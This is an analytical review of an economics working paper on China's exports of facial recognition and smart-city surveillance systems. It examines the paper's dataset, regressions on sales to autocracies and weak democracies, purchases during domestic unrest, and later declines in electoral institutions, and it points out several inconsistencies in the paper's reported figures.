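# "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI": China's sales of surveillance technology and the spread of authoritarian AI

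## The question and the data: what counts as trade in surveillance AI

In *Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI*, the economists Martin Beraja of MIT, Andrew Kao and David Y. Yang of Harvard, and Noam Yuchtman of Oxford study the world market in facial recognition and related technology. They use the term surveillance AI for these systems, which can identify or track people. They found that China exports more surveillance AI than any other country, and that autocracies and weak democracies buy disproportionately from China, especially in years of domestic unrest. Purchases in those years also coincided with a decline in the quality of the buyers' electoral institutions, so the economists suggest that China may be exporting its surveillance state along with the equipment.

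### Trade and the spread of democracy

"Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" presents its findings as a challenge to the belief that trade spreads liberal institutions. In 1999 Lawrence Summers, then US Treasury Secretary, told Democratic Party leaders that "economic development tends to bring democratization in its wake". He cited Korea, Taiwan and Argentina, and thought bringing countries into the world market was the best way to speed the process. A year later President Bill Clinton argued for China's entry into the World Trade Organization on similar grounds. He said membership "will not create a free society in China overnight" but would do more for freedom there than exclusion would.

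Some economic research supports this view. Marco Tabellini and Giacomo Magistretti, whom the paper cites, linked countries' moves towards democracy to their trade with democracies. Others, such as the economist Dani Rodrik, have been more sceptical about the political effects of globalisation.

Beraja and colleagues think the belief rested on three circumstances of the post-war decades: mature democracies led in innovation, they also led in exporting advanced goods, and those goods gave autocrats no particular help. It may be that none of these holds for surveillance AI. In a later commentary, *China is exporting its AI surveillance state*, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2024) recalled President George H. W. Bush's remark that no country could take in foreign goods and keep out foreign ideas. Bush had American ideas in mind, but the same reasoning could apply to autocratic ideas if an autocracy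 makes the goods.

Evidence about one technology can show exceptions to the old belief that trade makes countries more democratic, but it cannot settle how trade as a whole affects democracy. "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" concludes only that the effects of trade integration "could be ambiguous", depending on who sells the technology and who buys it.

### Facial recognition and smart cities

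A facial recognition system compares faces in photographs or video, stored or live, with a database of images. Some systems instead estimate the demographic make-up or mood of a crowd without identifying anyone. These descriptions come from *The Global Expansion of AI Surveillance* (Feldstein 2019), a report for the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, a think tank in Washington. The trade dataset also starts from this report.

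A smart city uses a network of sensors and connected devices to send data to the city's managers, who may use it to direct traffic, save energy or send out ambulances. Huawei, the Chinese telecommunications company, sells police forces a version it calls a "safe city", with cameras, analysis software and a command centre. It installed 1,800 high-definition cameras and 200 traffic surveillance systems in Nairobi, with a command centre supporting more than 9,000 police officers. Such equipment can help police find a driver who fled an accident or the organiser of a protest. Feldstein therefore treated the technology as "value neutral" and recorded where governments had it, without judging whether they used it lawfully.

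Beraja and colleagues use a broad and a narrow measure of trade in surveillance AI. The broad measure includes every surveillance AI deal they could find, reasoning that large facial recognition contracts usually involve some surveillance of public places. The narrow measure includes only smart city deals, where the buyer is normally a government.

### Versions of the study

The study began as a March 2022 memo for Brookings, *Exporting Autocracy via Trade in AI*, which set out the hypotheses and some early regressions. In January 2023 Brookings issued a full working paper, which used the term "facial recognition AI" and organised the results as two facts: China has an advantage in the technology, and autocracies and weak democracies tend to buy it from China. The link with unrest came under the second fact. In September 2023 the National Bureau of Economic Research (NBER) issued working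 paper 31676, which used the term "surveillance AI", made the link with unrest a third fact and added the decline in institutions.

The April 2025 revision finds that autocracies and weak democracies import more surveillance AI from all sources combined, relative to mature democracies and to their own imports of other advanced goods. Earlier versions showed whom these governments buy from, which could reflect the way China sells. The new result is evidence that they also have a stronger demand for the technology itself.

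The study is still a working paper. Kao's November 2025 CV lists it as "Resubmission invited" by the *American Economic Review*, a leading economics journal. This means the editors are willing to consider a revised manuscript but have not accepted it. The journal's list of *Forthcoming Articles* does not include the study.

### How the authors built the dataset

Governments record most trade in goods by customs category, but no category exists for AI. The authors therefore assembled a list of deals from public documents in three rounds.

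The dataset began with the bibliography of Feldstein's report, which has 1,300 citations covering 75 importing countries. A program downloaded the text of each source, using character recognition for images and Google Translate for foreign languages. Stanza, a language-processing package from Stanford, then identified the exporting country, the importing country, the year, the company and whether the deal concerned a smart city. At least one research assistant checked each result. Only 313 of the 1,300 citations described an actual trade deal.

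The second round covered the website of every company in Feldstein's report and news coverage of those companies. It added 15,351 sources, which went through the same software and human check, and brought the total to 1,377 deals. Feldstein had looked for purchases by governments, but the company websites also described sales to private businesses, so this round changed the kinds of deals in the data.

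A report about surveillance states might draw attention to some companies and miss others, so the authors took a list of 2,878 surveillance AI companies from Capital IQ, a financial database covering public and private firms, and repeated the search for every company they had not yet covered. This third round added 259 deals, so about 84% of the final dataset comes from companies that Feldstein had already named, and his choice of companies still has a large influence on it.

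The finished dataset has 1,636 deals between 2008 and 2021, from 36 exporting countries to 136 importing countries. China is the largest exporter with 250 deals, about 15% of the total, followed by the United States with 215. On the narrow measure, China leads with 158 smart city deals, followed by Germany with 124. Most of the analysis covers only the 100 largest economies, which leaves 1,488 deals, 238 of them Chinese and 211 American.

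One entry is Huawei's "safe city" service in Laos, a Chinese export from 2015. Another is a security system from the German company Bosch for the bridge between Hong Kong, Zhuhai and Macao. The system counts as a German export to China in 2018. A third entry is a 2020 Israeli sale to Brazil's federal police, under a headline about "digital intelligence" and the seizure of smugglers' assets. Nothing in that headline points to facial recognition, which indicates how much the broad measure covers.

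The authors tested the software on one company, Google. They read all 206 Google sources that the software had rejected and found that it had missed two deals, an error rate of about 1%. This suggests that the software rarely missed deals described in the pages it was given, though Google is probably an easy case because it is an American company that publishes mostly in English. The test could not detect deals that no company or newspaper ever described.

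Some of the deal counts are inconsistent within the same paper. The introduction to the Brookings paper gives 201 deals for China and 128 for the United States, a Chinese lead of 57%. The data section gives 250 and 215, a lead of 16%. In the 2025 revision, the summary table gives an average of 13.2 deals for each of the 100 importing countries, or about 1,320 in all, but the text gives 1,488. China leads on every count, but these discrepancies make the size of its lead less certain.

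"Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" compares surveillance AI with other advanced goods. It matches ten fields that the OECD, a club of mostly rich countries, had identified as frontier technologies, including robotics, genomics and drones, to 16 categories in the United Nations' trade statistics. The match is loose, since one category covers steam turbines and another covers radioactive materials. Because a count of press releases is hard to compare with a customs total in dollars, the main analysis uses a trade link, a yes-or-no measure of whether one country sells a given technology to another. A country that buys one camera system from China therefore counts the same as one that buys ten.

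### How the authors classify regimes

The data on political systems come from Polity IV, a project that rates each country's institutions from -10 (full autocracy) to +10 (full democracy). Beraja and colleagues group countries scoring below 7 as "autocracies and weak democracies" and call those scoring 7 or more mature democracies. They reason that low-scoring governments are the most likely to use surveillance AI for repression rather than public safety. This is an assumption, because the deal records do not show how buyers used the equipment.

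The paper is inconsistent about the threshold. The authors twice define the low-scoring group as countries "below 6", but they use a score under 7 in the regressions, the map and the table notes. Polity scores are whole numbers, so under the first definition a country with exactly 6 would belong to neither group. The summary table has 52 autocracies and weak democracies and 48 mature democracies, but elsewhere the authors give the shares as 63.3% and 36.7%.

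A single cut-off also puts a one-party state and a flawed electoral democracy in the same group. Feldstein used four categories, based on an average of three democracy ratings, according to the Carnegie Endowment's *AI Global Surveillance Technology* page. He found AI surveillance in 51% of liberal democracies, 41% of electoral democracies, 41% of electoral autocracies and 37% of closed autocracies. He concluded that regime type was "a poor predictor" of adoption.

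That conclusion is compatible with the trade study, which measures something different. Feldstein counted governments that had any such system, and rich democracies buy more of most technologies. The trade data show the same pattern, with an average of 18.2 purchases per mature democracy and 8.5 per autocracy or weak democracy. The difference between regimes that Beraja and colleagues report appears once they adjust for income and for trade in other advanced goods, or look at who the supplier is.

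### What the records leave out

The dataset records announcements, so a system that does little or is never used would look much the same in it as one with working facial recognition. In Thailand, for example, a minister praised a smart city project in Phuket as a way to track tourists, but the technology expert Somkiat Tangkitvanich told Feldstein that it amounted to free Wi-Fi.

It is also hard to tell from a document whether a system uses AI. In *Critiquing Carnegie's AI Surveillance Paper*, IPVM, a video surveillance trade publication, found that several of Feldstein's sources described ordinary cameras, including two case studies from 2009. Another source was about a Canadian city's sensors for leaking water pipes. Feldstein corrected some entries and explained that he had never counted others, including the water sensors. The research assistants on the trade study rejected three quarters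 of his citations and may well have removed such cases too, but they had to judge from the same kind of material.

IPVM also objected that such rankings favor companies whose sales are well documented. Huawei and IBM publish accounts of their city projects, but Hikvision, a Chinese camera maker, sells AI cameras as a standard product in nearly every country, and most of those sales need no announcement. In this respect, the data probably understate China's exports.

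Sales to private businesses raise a different difficulty, because a shopping centre's cameras are not obviously part of a surveillance state. "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" includes these sales because many are subcontracts for governments or have some connection with public procurement. A better answer is the paper's smart city measure, which gives similar results for the main trade patterns.

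Contract values are known for only about 5% of deals, or at most about eighty contracts. Among those, the median is $22.5 million for Chinese deals and $21.5 million for others, so there is no sign that Chinese deals are typically smaller or larger. But contract values vary widely. Feldstein reports that Uganda agreed to pay Huawei $126 million for one facial recognition system, and a purchase of that size still counts as one deal.

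The most serious gap in the data is secret deals. Feldstein left Azerbaijan, Belarus and several other countries out of his index because there was too little evidence to verify AI surveillance there. The trade data treat a pair of countries with no announced deal as having no trade. This would have little effect on comparisons between exporters if companies everywhere concealed the same share of their sales. But American companies face more criticism at home, so they may hide their sales to autocracies while Chinese companies advertise theirs. China would then appear to favour autocracies more than its competitors do, even if the only difference was how openly companies reported their sales.

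Beraja and colleagues reply that companies issue press releases even about customers with poor reputations, and reproduce an American announcement of a deal with Kuwait beside a Chinese one with Saudi Arabia. They add that many of their tests compare Chinese sales only with other Chinese sales. When they repeated the comparisons between China and the rest of the world without American exports, the results hardly changed. This answers the concern about American firms well, but German, Israeli or Japanese firms could still be similarly discreet. The tests within China's exports also depend on Chinese companies being equally open about all their customers. But Huawei has removed from its website a case study of its work in Belgrade, where its plan for 1,000 cameras caused a public outcry.

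## Does China specialise in surveillance AI, and does it sell more to autocracies?

China has a modest lead over the United States in surveillance AI deals among the 100 largest economies, 238 to 211, and a larger lead in partner countries, 83 to 57. Beraja and colleagues write that China has "roughly twice as many" partner countries, but that phrase dates from January 2023, when they counted only 48 American partners. American companies made more deals per partner country, about 3.7 compared with 2.9 for Chinese companies.

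China exports large amounts of almost everything, so a lead in one product does not show that China specialises in that product. Economists test for specialisation by looking for a comparative advantage, meaning that a country exports more of one kind of good than its exports of other goods would predict.

### Measuring China's advantage

Beraja and colleagues estimate the following equation:

tradeᵢⱼₛ = β₀ + β₁Chinaᵢ + β₂AIₛ + β₃(Chinaᵢ × AIₛ) + Xᵢⱼ + uᵢⱼₛ

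Each observation combines an exporter i, an importer j and a technology s. The outcome is 1 if there is a trade link and 0 if there isn't. China is 1 when the exporter is China, and AI is 1 when the technology is surveillance AI. X is the set of controls, which always includes both countries' GDP and the distance between them, and u is the part of the outcome that the equation doesn't explain.

β₁ is the difference between China and other exporters in the other frontier technologies. β₂ is the difference between AI and those technologies for exporters other than China. β₃ is the interaction coefficient, which measures how much the gap between AI and the other technologies changes when the exporter is China. Subtracting the other technologies removes anything that raises all of China's advanced exports equally, such as good shipping links or friendly relations with a buyer.

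The estimate of β₃ is 0.474, with a standard error of 0.030. The standard error measures uncertainty, and the true value usually lies within two standard errors of the estimate. The coefficients give the following probabilities of a trade link, relative to other exporters' sales of other frontier technologies:

| Exporter | Other frontier technologies | Surveillance AI | Gap |
|---|---|---|---|
| Other countries | 0 | -0.356 | -0.356 |
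| China | -0.026 | +0.092 | +0.118 |
| Difference | -0.026 | +0.448 | +0.474 |

"Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" states that China is 47.4 percentage points more likely to export AI than other frontier technologies, but this misdescribes the coefficient. By the paper's own estimates, China's gap between AI and other frontier technologies is only about 12 points. The other 36 points arise because other countries are much less likely to export AI than other frontier technologies. Only 33 of the 100 largest economies export any surveillance AI, so the 0.474 coefficient compares China with an average country that has little or no AI industry.

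When China is compared with the United States alone, the interaction coefficient is 0.172 (standard error 0.043). The number of observations implies that each exporter had 149 possible buyers, although the paper describes a sample of 100 countries. China's 26 extra partners are about 17% of 149, so the difference in the raw counts is close to the coefficient.

Even the 12-point gap is doubtful. In a separate regression that uses only Chinese exports, China is 60 points less likely to sell AI than other frontier technologies to mature democracies, and 38 points less likely to sell it to autocracies and weak democracies. Both gaps are wider than the 36-point gap for other exporters. The paper does not explain why these results conflict. The controls may be the cause, if the regressions let GDP and distance affect AI differently from other goods. The 12-point gap would then describe China's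 sales after an adjustment for its size, rather than its actual sales. The size of the 0.474 estimate would also depend heavily on that adjustment, and the comparison with the United States would be easier to trust.

The estimate is stable across samples. It stays between 0.461 and 0.475 with added controls for borders, trade agreements, language, law, religion and geography. It is 0.383 for smart city deals, 0.444 for deals from Feldstein's report alone and 0.494 without American exports.

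The standard error is probably too small, because the usual methods understate uncertainty when only one exporter is China. As a better check, Beraja and colleagues put every other exporter in China's place in the equation. No other country had so large a coefficient, and the United States was more than ten points behind. They also put each of the other technologies in AI's place, and found that China had a moderate advantage in radioactive materials, steam turbines and lasers, but a larger one in AI. These checks are good evidence that China ranks first, though they do not settle how far ahead it is.

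### Possible causes of China's lead

The main explanation Beraja and colleagues give is the "home-market effect", which they trace to the economists Staffan Linder and Paul Krugman. A country with strong demand for a product at home tends to become an exporter of it, because its firms can grow and improve the product there before selling it abroad. In China, much of the home demand for surveillance AI comes from the police. Beraja and colleagues offered this explanation as a hypothesis in the 2022 memo. By July 2023 they wrote that they "show" that state demand leads to more exports, and in the 2025 version they write that it "appears" to. The 2025 wording is more accurate, because the trade data do not measure what the Chinese government buys.

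Industrial policy is another possible cause. China published a national AI development plan in 2017, and its AI firms receive subsidies, tax incentives and help recruiting and training staff. Subtracting other frontier technologies removes the effect of China's support for all its advanced industries, but not of support aimed at AI.

The evidence about government data is more direct. Facial recognition software needs many images of the same faces from different angles, and police cameras supply them. A firm that analyses this video for the police may be able to reuse the data, or an algorithm trained on it, in a product that helps shops track their customers. Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman (2022), in *Data-intensive Innovation and the State*, tested whether access to such data leads firms to develop more commercial software.

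The researchers identified 7,837 Chinese facial recognition firms and matched them with nearly three million government contracts from 2013 to 2019. In one contract, a police department in Heilongjiang province ordered a system that could store and analyse at least 30 million facial images. The researchers then counted the new software each firm registered with the government and used a neural network to sort it into commercial and government products.

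A police contract also brings money, reputation and connections, so comparing firms with and without contracts would not isolate the effect of data. The researchers instead compared two groups of firms that had all won police contracts. For 387 firms, the first contract came from a prefecture (an administrative area below the province) with many surveillance cameras per person, and for 532 it came from a prefecture with few. Over the next three years, the first group released 1.9 more commercial products than the second, an increase of 20.2% on its earlier output, and 2.9 more government products, an increase of 51.9%.

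The firms in camera-rich areas were already larger, with an average of 27 earlier products compared with 21, so they might have grown faster anyway. But the two groups' output followed the same trend before the contracts. Adjusting for firms' age, capital and earlier output, or leaving out contracts from Beijing and Shanghai, also hardly changed the result. This is fairly strong evidence that police data help Chinese firms develop products.

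The study is weaker evidence about trade. It counts software releases rather than exports and covers only Chinese firms, so it cannot show how much of China's lead over Germany or the United States comes from data. Earlier work by the same group did find that firms became more likely to export after winning police contracts. Firms in areas with few cameras also released about 5.8 more commercial products in the three years after their first contract. This would fit with state demand helping firms even without much data, although some of these firms were probably already growing.

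### Sales to autocracies and weak democracies

To see which governments buy surveillance AI, Beraja and colleagues replaced the marker for China in the equation with one for importers that are autocracies or weak democracies. Across all exporters, a country is 3.8 percentage points less likely to sell other frontier technologies to an autocracy or weak democracy than to a mature democracy. For AI, the interaction coefficient is +0.033 (standard error 0.007), which almost cancels that difference. Autocracies and weak democracies therefore buy surveillance AI from about as many countries as mature democracies do, although they have fewer suppliers of other advanced goods.

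This is weaker evidence of stronger demand for surveillance than "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" suggests. Most pairs of countries trade no surveillance AI. If no country sold any, both groups of importers would import none, yet the same calculation would give a coefficient of about 0.038, slightly more than the actual estimate.

The evidence about China's own customers is better. Using only Chinese exports, "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" estimates an autocratic bias of 0.222 (standard error 0.103). This means that the probability of China selling AI, relative to other frontier technologies, is 22 percentage points higher when the buyer is an autocracy or weak democracy. The paper calls this "a 22% increase in the probability" of a sale, but a 22% increase on a probability of 50% would be only 11 points. In the January 2023 version, Beraja and colleagues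 described the same number as 0.22 standard deviations. The estimate is imprecise, with a 95% confidence interval of about 2 to 42 points.

The table gives the estimates for China and the United States, with standard errors in brackets:

| Deals included | China | United States |
|---|---|---|
| All | 0.222 (0.103) | -0.015 (0.077) |
| Smart city only | 0.243 (0.106) | 0.023 (0.081) |
| All, adjusted for the exporter's aid | 0.218 (0.106) | 0.007 (0.079) |
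| Before 2018 only | 0.166 (0.099) | -0.230 (0.104) |

In a single regression covering both exporters, the difference between them is 0.324 (standard error 0.103). Subtracting the separate estimates gives 0.237, so its size depends somewhat on the method. In that regression, China was no more likely than the United States to sell AI to mature democracies (-0.027, standard error 0.081). China's lead over the United States in the number of customers therefore seems to come from autocracies and weak democracies.

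Beraja and colleagues also estimated the bias for every other exporter and found none as large as China's. AI was the only frontier technology that China sold disproportionately to autocracies and weak democracies. However, China probably sells most of the other technologies to nearly every country, so measuring only whether a country buys them could hide a bias. When the researchers repeated the test using the amount of trade, the bias in AI remained, at 0.805 standard deviations (0.343), and the other technologies still showed almost none.

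The published figures are inconsistent on the share of China's deals that went to autocracies and weak democracies. In September 2023, Beraja and colleagues put it at 44%, compared with 24% for the United States. Their summary table implies a Chinese share of about 60%. It lists an average of 2.2 Chinese deals for each of 52 autocracies and weak democracies and 1.6 for each of 48 mature democracies, or about 114 deals out of 191. The same calculation for the United States gives 27%. The table's averages also fall about 47 short of the 238 Chinese deals reported in the text. Even if all the missing deals went to mature democracies, the share would be 48%, still above the stated 44%. The 2025 version drops the percentages and describes China's deals as "nearly equally split", but keeps the same averages.

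On any of these figures, the share of sales going to autocracies or weak democracies is about twice as high for China as for the United States. But just over half of the importing countries are in that group, so an exporter that sold equally to every country would have a share of about 52%. China therefore looks close to neutral in the raw numbers, while the United States sells mostly to mature democracies. The American tilt disappears after adjusting for GDP and distance, and the Chinese bias appears only in the adjusted comparison with other technologies.

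### Other explanations for the bias

China's foreign aid could produce the same pattern. A government that already has Chinese-built infrastructure may choose Chinese cameras because they are compatible with it, and autocracies may receive more of that aid. When Beraja and colleagues adjusted for total Chinese aid, the estimate fell only from 0.222 to 0.218, and countries that received more aid were not noticeably more likely to buy AI. With narrower measures of aid, the estimate ranged from 0.197 to 0.231. Aid in general therefore explains little of the bias. Beraja and colleagues had no data on subsidies for the AI exports themselves, so they could not test whether China provides them.

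Published sales restrictions by American companies do not appear to explain the difference between American and Chinese exports. Three of the 23 American companies in the data had such restrictions: IBM restricted sales by regime type, Microsoft stopped selling to police departments and Google stopped selling to governments. Microsoft's policy came first, in 2018, so "Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" repeats the analysis with earlier deals only. If the restrictions had left autocratic markets to China, American exports should have been less tilted towards mature democracies in those earlier deals, but they were more tilted than in the full data. American firms may still have avoided some customers before they had a written policy.

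The same test weakens the result for China. The estimate falls to 0.166 with a standard error of 0.099, so it is no longer clearly different from zero, though this may be only because the restriction removes more than half of the deals. The tables also probably contain an error. The Chinese estimates for deals before 2018 match those for deals from Feldstein's report to three decimal places, although the samples should differ. Until the authors correct or explain this, neither set of Chinese estimates is a reliable check.

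Price is a more serious alternative explanation. Beraja and colleagues accept that Chinese systems may suit autocracies because of their price or particular features, but they cannot test this with their data. Few records give a contract's value, and they do not know how much equipment each contract covered, so two contracts worth $20 million each could cover very different numbers of cameras. If Chinese equipment is cheaper, poorer countries would tend to choose it whatever their politics, and autocracies and weak democracies are poorer on average.

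The controls do not remove this problem, because they adjust for a country's total GDP rather than its income per person. A large poor country and a small rich one can have the same total. The paper's results suggest that income per person matters. The paper repeats the test with 167 other traits of the importing countries, comparing those above and below the median on each trait. Countries with above-median national income per person had a coefficient of -0.242, as large as the estimate for regime type but in the opposite direction. Countries with more televisions, telephones and cars per person also bought less AI from China, relative to other technologies.

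Some governments may also turn to China because they cannot buy the technology at home. Among autocracies and weak democracies, those with less AI investment of their own bought more from China. Beraja and colleagues made this one of their main results in the January 2023 version of their paper, but in the 2025 version it appears only in a footnote and an appendix.

Country size also predicts Chinese sales about as well as regime type. The coefficient is 0.290 for energy production, 0.237 for the labour force and 0.215 for population. These traits may partly reflect income as well, because a country with more people but the same total GDP has less income per person. As Beraja and colleagues emphasise, regime type has one of the largest coefficients. Only 11 of the 167 other traits have a larger one in either direction, but some of those 11 have no obvious link to surveillance. The largest,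 at -0.363, is for book titles published per person, which is probably another sign of wealth and education.

Other political traits on the list have weaker associations. The coefficient is -0.120 for the effectiveness of the legislature and 0.028 for the competitiveness of candidate nominations. One might expect stronger associations if China's sales closely followed political repression, although these traits are cruder measures of democracy than the Polity score.

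The authors tested the traits one at a time, so the list cannot show which of them matter once the others are taken into account. A regression with both regime type and income per person would directly test whether China's customers are distinctive for their politics or mainly for being poor, but the 2025 version does not include one.

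## Do autocracies buy when they face unrest, and do their institutions then decline?

Income and most other differences between countries change slowly, so one way to separate the effects of politics from those of poverty is to follow the same country over time and see when it buys. Beraja and colleagues used this approach to examine whether countries buy more when they face domestic unrest. They reason that Chinese companies developed many of their surveillance products in response to unrest in China, so foreign governments facing unrest should want them too. If so, demand for political control would help explain China's autocratic bias.

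### How the study measures unrest

The data on unrest come from the Global Database of Events, Language, and Tone (GDELT), which uses software to extract events from news articles around the world. Each event has a date, a place and one of 20 main types, which range from public statements to mass violence. Beraja and colleagues count 12 of these types as unrest and find 18,449,402 such events.

The 12 types include protests, assaults and fighting, but also sanctions, investigations, demands and disapproval. *CAMEO SCALE*, by the political scientist Philip Schrodt, classes a lawsuit as disapproval and a corruption inquiry as an investigation. It also scores events by severity, from -2 for a lawsuit to -10 for mass killings, but the trade study appears to count them all equally. The study does not mention removing disputes between countries, so a foreign embargo might count as domestic unrest.

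A more serious problem is that many of the events counted as unrest are things governments do to their opponents. In Schrodt's list, "coerce" covers arrests, curfews, bans on political parties and violent repression. Two of the three sample headlines Beraja and colleagues give for unrest are about arrests, one of eight activists in Laos and the other of two monks in a Tibetan area of China. A government might arrest its critics and buy cameras as part of the same crackdown. The data would then show a purchase in a year of unrest even if the number of protests had not changed.

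The counts also depend on press attention. The UK's Office for National Statistics found that GDELT overrepresents Western media, especially American outlets. This may be one reason why mature democracies average 6,669 unrest events on this measure, while autocracies and weak democracies average 5,289. Following each country over time removes constant differences in coverage, but not sudden changes. If more foreign reporters cover a country one year, they may report more of its protests and more of its technology contracts. Since the deal data come partly from news coverage, purchases and unrest could then appear to rise together.

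### Purchases in years of unrest

Beraja and colleagues estimate the following equation for autocracies and weak democracies:

tradeⱼₜ = β₀ + Σₕ βₕ unrestⱼₕ + αₜ + γⱼ + uⱼₜ

The outcome is 1 if country j bought any surveillance AI from China in year t, and 0 otherwise. The sum covers unrest in the same year and in the two years on either side. The country effect γⱼ removes anything constant about a country, such as its size or location, and the year effect αₜ removes anything that affects all countries in the same year, such as the growth of China's AI industry. Each βₕ is the change in the probability of a purchase when unrest is one standard deviation higher.

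The table gives the estimates without further controls, with standard errors in brackets:

| Exports and buyers | Two years before unrest | Same year | One year after | Two years after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Chinese AI to autocracies and weak democracies | -0.025 (0.021) | 0.073 (0.041) | -0.024 (0.013) | 0.007 (0.013) |
| Chinese AI to mature democracies | 0.021 (0.038) | -0.055 (0.049) | 0.009 (0.021) | -0.008 (0.024) |
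| Other Chinese frontier technologies to autocracies and weak democracies | 0.079 (0.050) | 0.023 (0.061) | -0.017 (0.017) | -0.016 (0.019) |
| American AI to autocracies and weak democracies | 0.071 (0.055) | 0.110 (0.152) | -0.165 (0.096) | 0.175 (0.139) |

An autocracy or weak democracy was therefore about 7 percentage points more likely to buy Chinese surveillance AI in a year when its unrest was one standard deviation higher. The estimate rises to between 9.4 and 9.7 points (standard error about 4.8) with controls for each country's time trend, total trade and GDP. For smart city deals, it is between 4.0 and 5.6 points. These effects are large because the average country in this group made only 2.2 purchases from China in 14 years, which means its chance of buying in any one year was at most about 16%.

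The estimates are also imprecise. Without controls, the 95% confidence interval runs from about -1 to 15 points, and with all the controls it only just excludes zero. It is unclear which countries and years the sample covers. The regression has 1,226 observations, but 52 countries over 14 years would give 728, so it must include other countries or years.

Mature democracies show no increase in purchases during unrest. The gap between the two groups is about 13 points (standard error about 6), so it is probably not due to chance, provided one standard deviation of unrest means the same thing in both. This is some of the better evidence that the buyer's political system matters.

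Comparisons between countries give more mixed results. Beraja and colleagues tested 167 country traits against China's exports and found that countries with more riots bought relatively more Chinese AI (a coefficient of 0.214). But the coefficient was only 0.034 for anti-government demonstrations and -0.064 for general strikes. If protest were the main reason for buying, one might expect demonstrations to matter about as much as riots.

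### What annual data can show about cause

In the 2025 abstract, Beraja and colleagues write that autocracies and weak democracies are especially likely to buy from China "following domestic unrest". The 2023 abstract's wording, "in years of domestic unrest", describes the result better, because purchases rose in the same year as the unrest and were, if anything, slightly lower than usual the year after.

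Annual data cannot show whether unrest or a purchase came first within a year. A government that signed a contract in February and faced protests in October would look the same as one that faced the protests first. Large contracts also take time to negotiate, so talks on a deal announced during unrest may have begun before it. Surveillance can cause protest, as Huawei's cameras did in Belgrade. A disputed election could also cause both protests and new police spending.

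Beraja and colleagues argue that unrest probably causes the purchases, because purchases were not already rising beforehand. This is evidence against a gradual build-up, such as a government expanding its police over several years. But something else in the same year could still have caused both the unrest and the purchases. A crackdown is an obvious candidate, since the unrest measure includes arrests and curfews.

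The evidence about the years before unrest is also weaker than it looks. In the January 2023 version, Beraja and colleagues estimated the figure for purchases one year before unrest at -0.068, with a standard error of 0.153. This gives a 95% confidence interval of about -37 to 23 points. Later versions use that year as the reference and report no estimate for it, so the claim that purchases were not already rising before unrest depends mostly on the estimate for two years before.

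### Is the pattern specific to Chinese AI?

Beraja and colleagues found no significant increase in purchases of surveillance AI from the United States by countries facing unrest, so they conclude that these countries particularly want the Chinese technology. In their 2024 commentary, Beraja, Yang and Yuchtman made the stronger claim that these governments import the technology from China "but not from the US" during unrest.

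The estimates do not support such a clear contrast. The American figure for the same year is 0.110, higher than the Chinese one, and it rises to 0.236 with controls. Its standard error is about 0.14 to 0.15, so the data are consistent with no effect or with an effect larger than China's. American companies made only 0.8 deals per autocracy or weak democracy over the whole period, so there is very little data to analyse.

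The Chinese and American estimates may be on different scales. The Chinese outcome is whether a country bought anything. But Beraja and colleagues labelled the American outcome "Standardized trade deals" in January 2023, which would mean the amount of trade in standard deviations, and the 2025 table does not describe it as a yes-or-no measure. The appendix also reports Chinese sales in standard deviations. On that scale, with all the controls, the Chinese estimate is 0.231 (standard error 0.088). The American estimate with all the controls is 0.236 (0.139), so the two effects are almost the same size if the American table also uses standard deviations.

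The comparison with China's other frontier technologies gives a little more support. The estimate for those goods is close to zero, and none of them individually showed the same pattern as AI. But the confidence interval around that estimate, about -10 to 14 points, includes the estimate for AI. The comparison also uses a different outcome, which is whether a country's purchases of these goods were above average.

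Beraja and colleagues repeated the analysis with Chinese arms exports, using data from the Stockholm International Peace Research Institute. Arms imports followed a similar pattern to surveillance AI imports. Chinese investment in infrastructure and construction did not change with unrest, so governments were probably not buying more AI simply because China was doing more business with them in those years.

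The result for arms makes it more plausible that governments bought the AI for political control. It also makes AI look less distinctive, since a government under pressure may buy whatever coercive equipment it can get. The authors describe the imports as part of "a concerted effort to enhance the power of coercive regimes".

### The decline in electoral institutions

If purchases during unrest are part of such an effort, elections might get worse in the same countries. Beraja and colleagues test this with the National Elections Across Democracy and Autocracy dataset (NELDA), which the political scientists Susan Hyde and Nikolay Marinov created. It records details of each election, such as whether the government allowed opposition parties or harassed their leaders.

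The trade study combines 27 of these questions into an index, giving less weight to questions whose answers largely repeat one another. The index's four parts are fair elections, no media bias, peaceful elections and election monitors. Countries that hold no elections get the lowest score. The average score is -0.4 for autocracies and weak democracies and 0.3 for mature democracies.

"Exporting the Surveillance State via Trade in AI" uses this index because Polity scores change little over time. But the correlation between the two measures within countries is only 0.178, so the index often falls when the Polity score does not. One of only two questions in the part on media bias also seems to count in the wrong direction. A country loses points if reports critical of the government's handling of an election reached large numbers of people, which would normally be a sign of a freer press.

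For each country, the authors add up purchases of Chinese surveillance AI in years of high unrest and compare the total with the change in the index between 2005–2007 and the end of the period. High unrest means above the median in the paper's text but more than one standard deviation above the mean in the table notes, and the final years are 2019–2021 in the text but 2018–2020 in the notes.

Across 46 autocracies and weak democracies, purchases one standard deviation higher were associated with a fall of 0.556 in the index (standard error 0.209). That is nearly as large as the index's standard deviation across these countries, which is 0.6. The estimate ranges from -0.526 to -0.704 with controls for total AI imports, unrest, trade or GDP. The overall index shows no clear decline for mature democracies.

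The pattern was similar when autocracies and weak democracies bought surveillance AI from the United States during high unrest. Their institutions declined by an estimated 0.671, but the standard error was 0.360, so the result could be due to chance. The Bulletin of the Atomic Scientists' *How AI surveillance threatens democracy everywhere* (2024), which covered the study, reported that weak democracies deteriorated whichever country supplied the technology. This weakens the idea that China is exporting its own political system. It would fit better with governments that are already becoming more repressive and buy from any willing seller, most often China.

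The result for smart city deals is much weaker, at -0.206 (0.240). Beraja and colleagues call it similar but smaller, but it is not distinguishable from zero. If governments bought these systems as part of a move towards political control, one would expect this measure to show a decline at least as clearly as the broad one.

The results also differ across the parts of the index. The table shows them for autocracies and weak democracies, from this comparison and from a second test that follows countries year by year and looks at their elections over the following three years. The two columns use different scales.

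| Part of the index | Change over the whole period | Next three years |
|---|---|---|
| Overall | -0.556 (0.209) | -0.106 (0.032) |
| Fair elections | 0.091 (0.340) | -0.107 (0.031) |
| No media bias | -0.357 (0.213) | -0.068 (0.046) |
| Peaceful elections | -0.774 (0.197) | -0.128 (0.039) |
| Election monitors | -0.473 (0.107) | -0.013 (0.038) |

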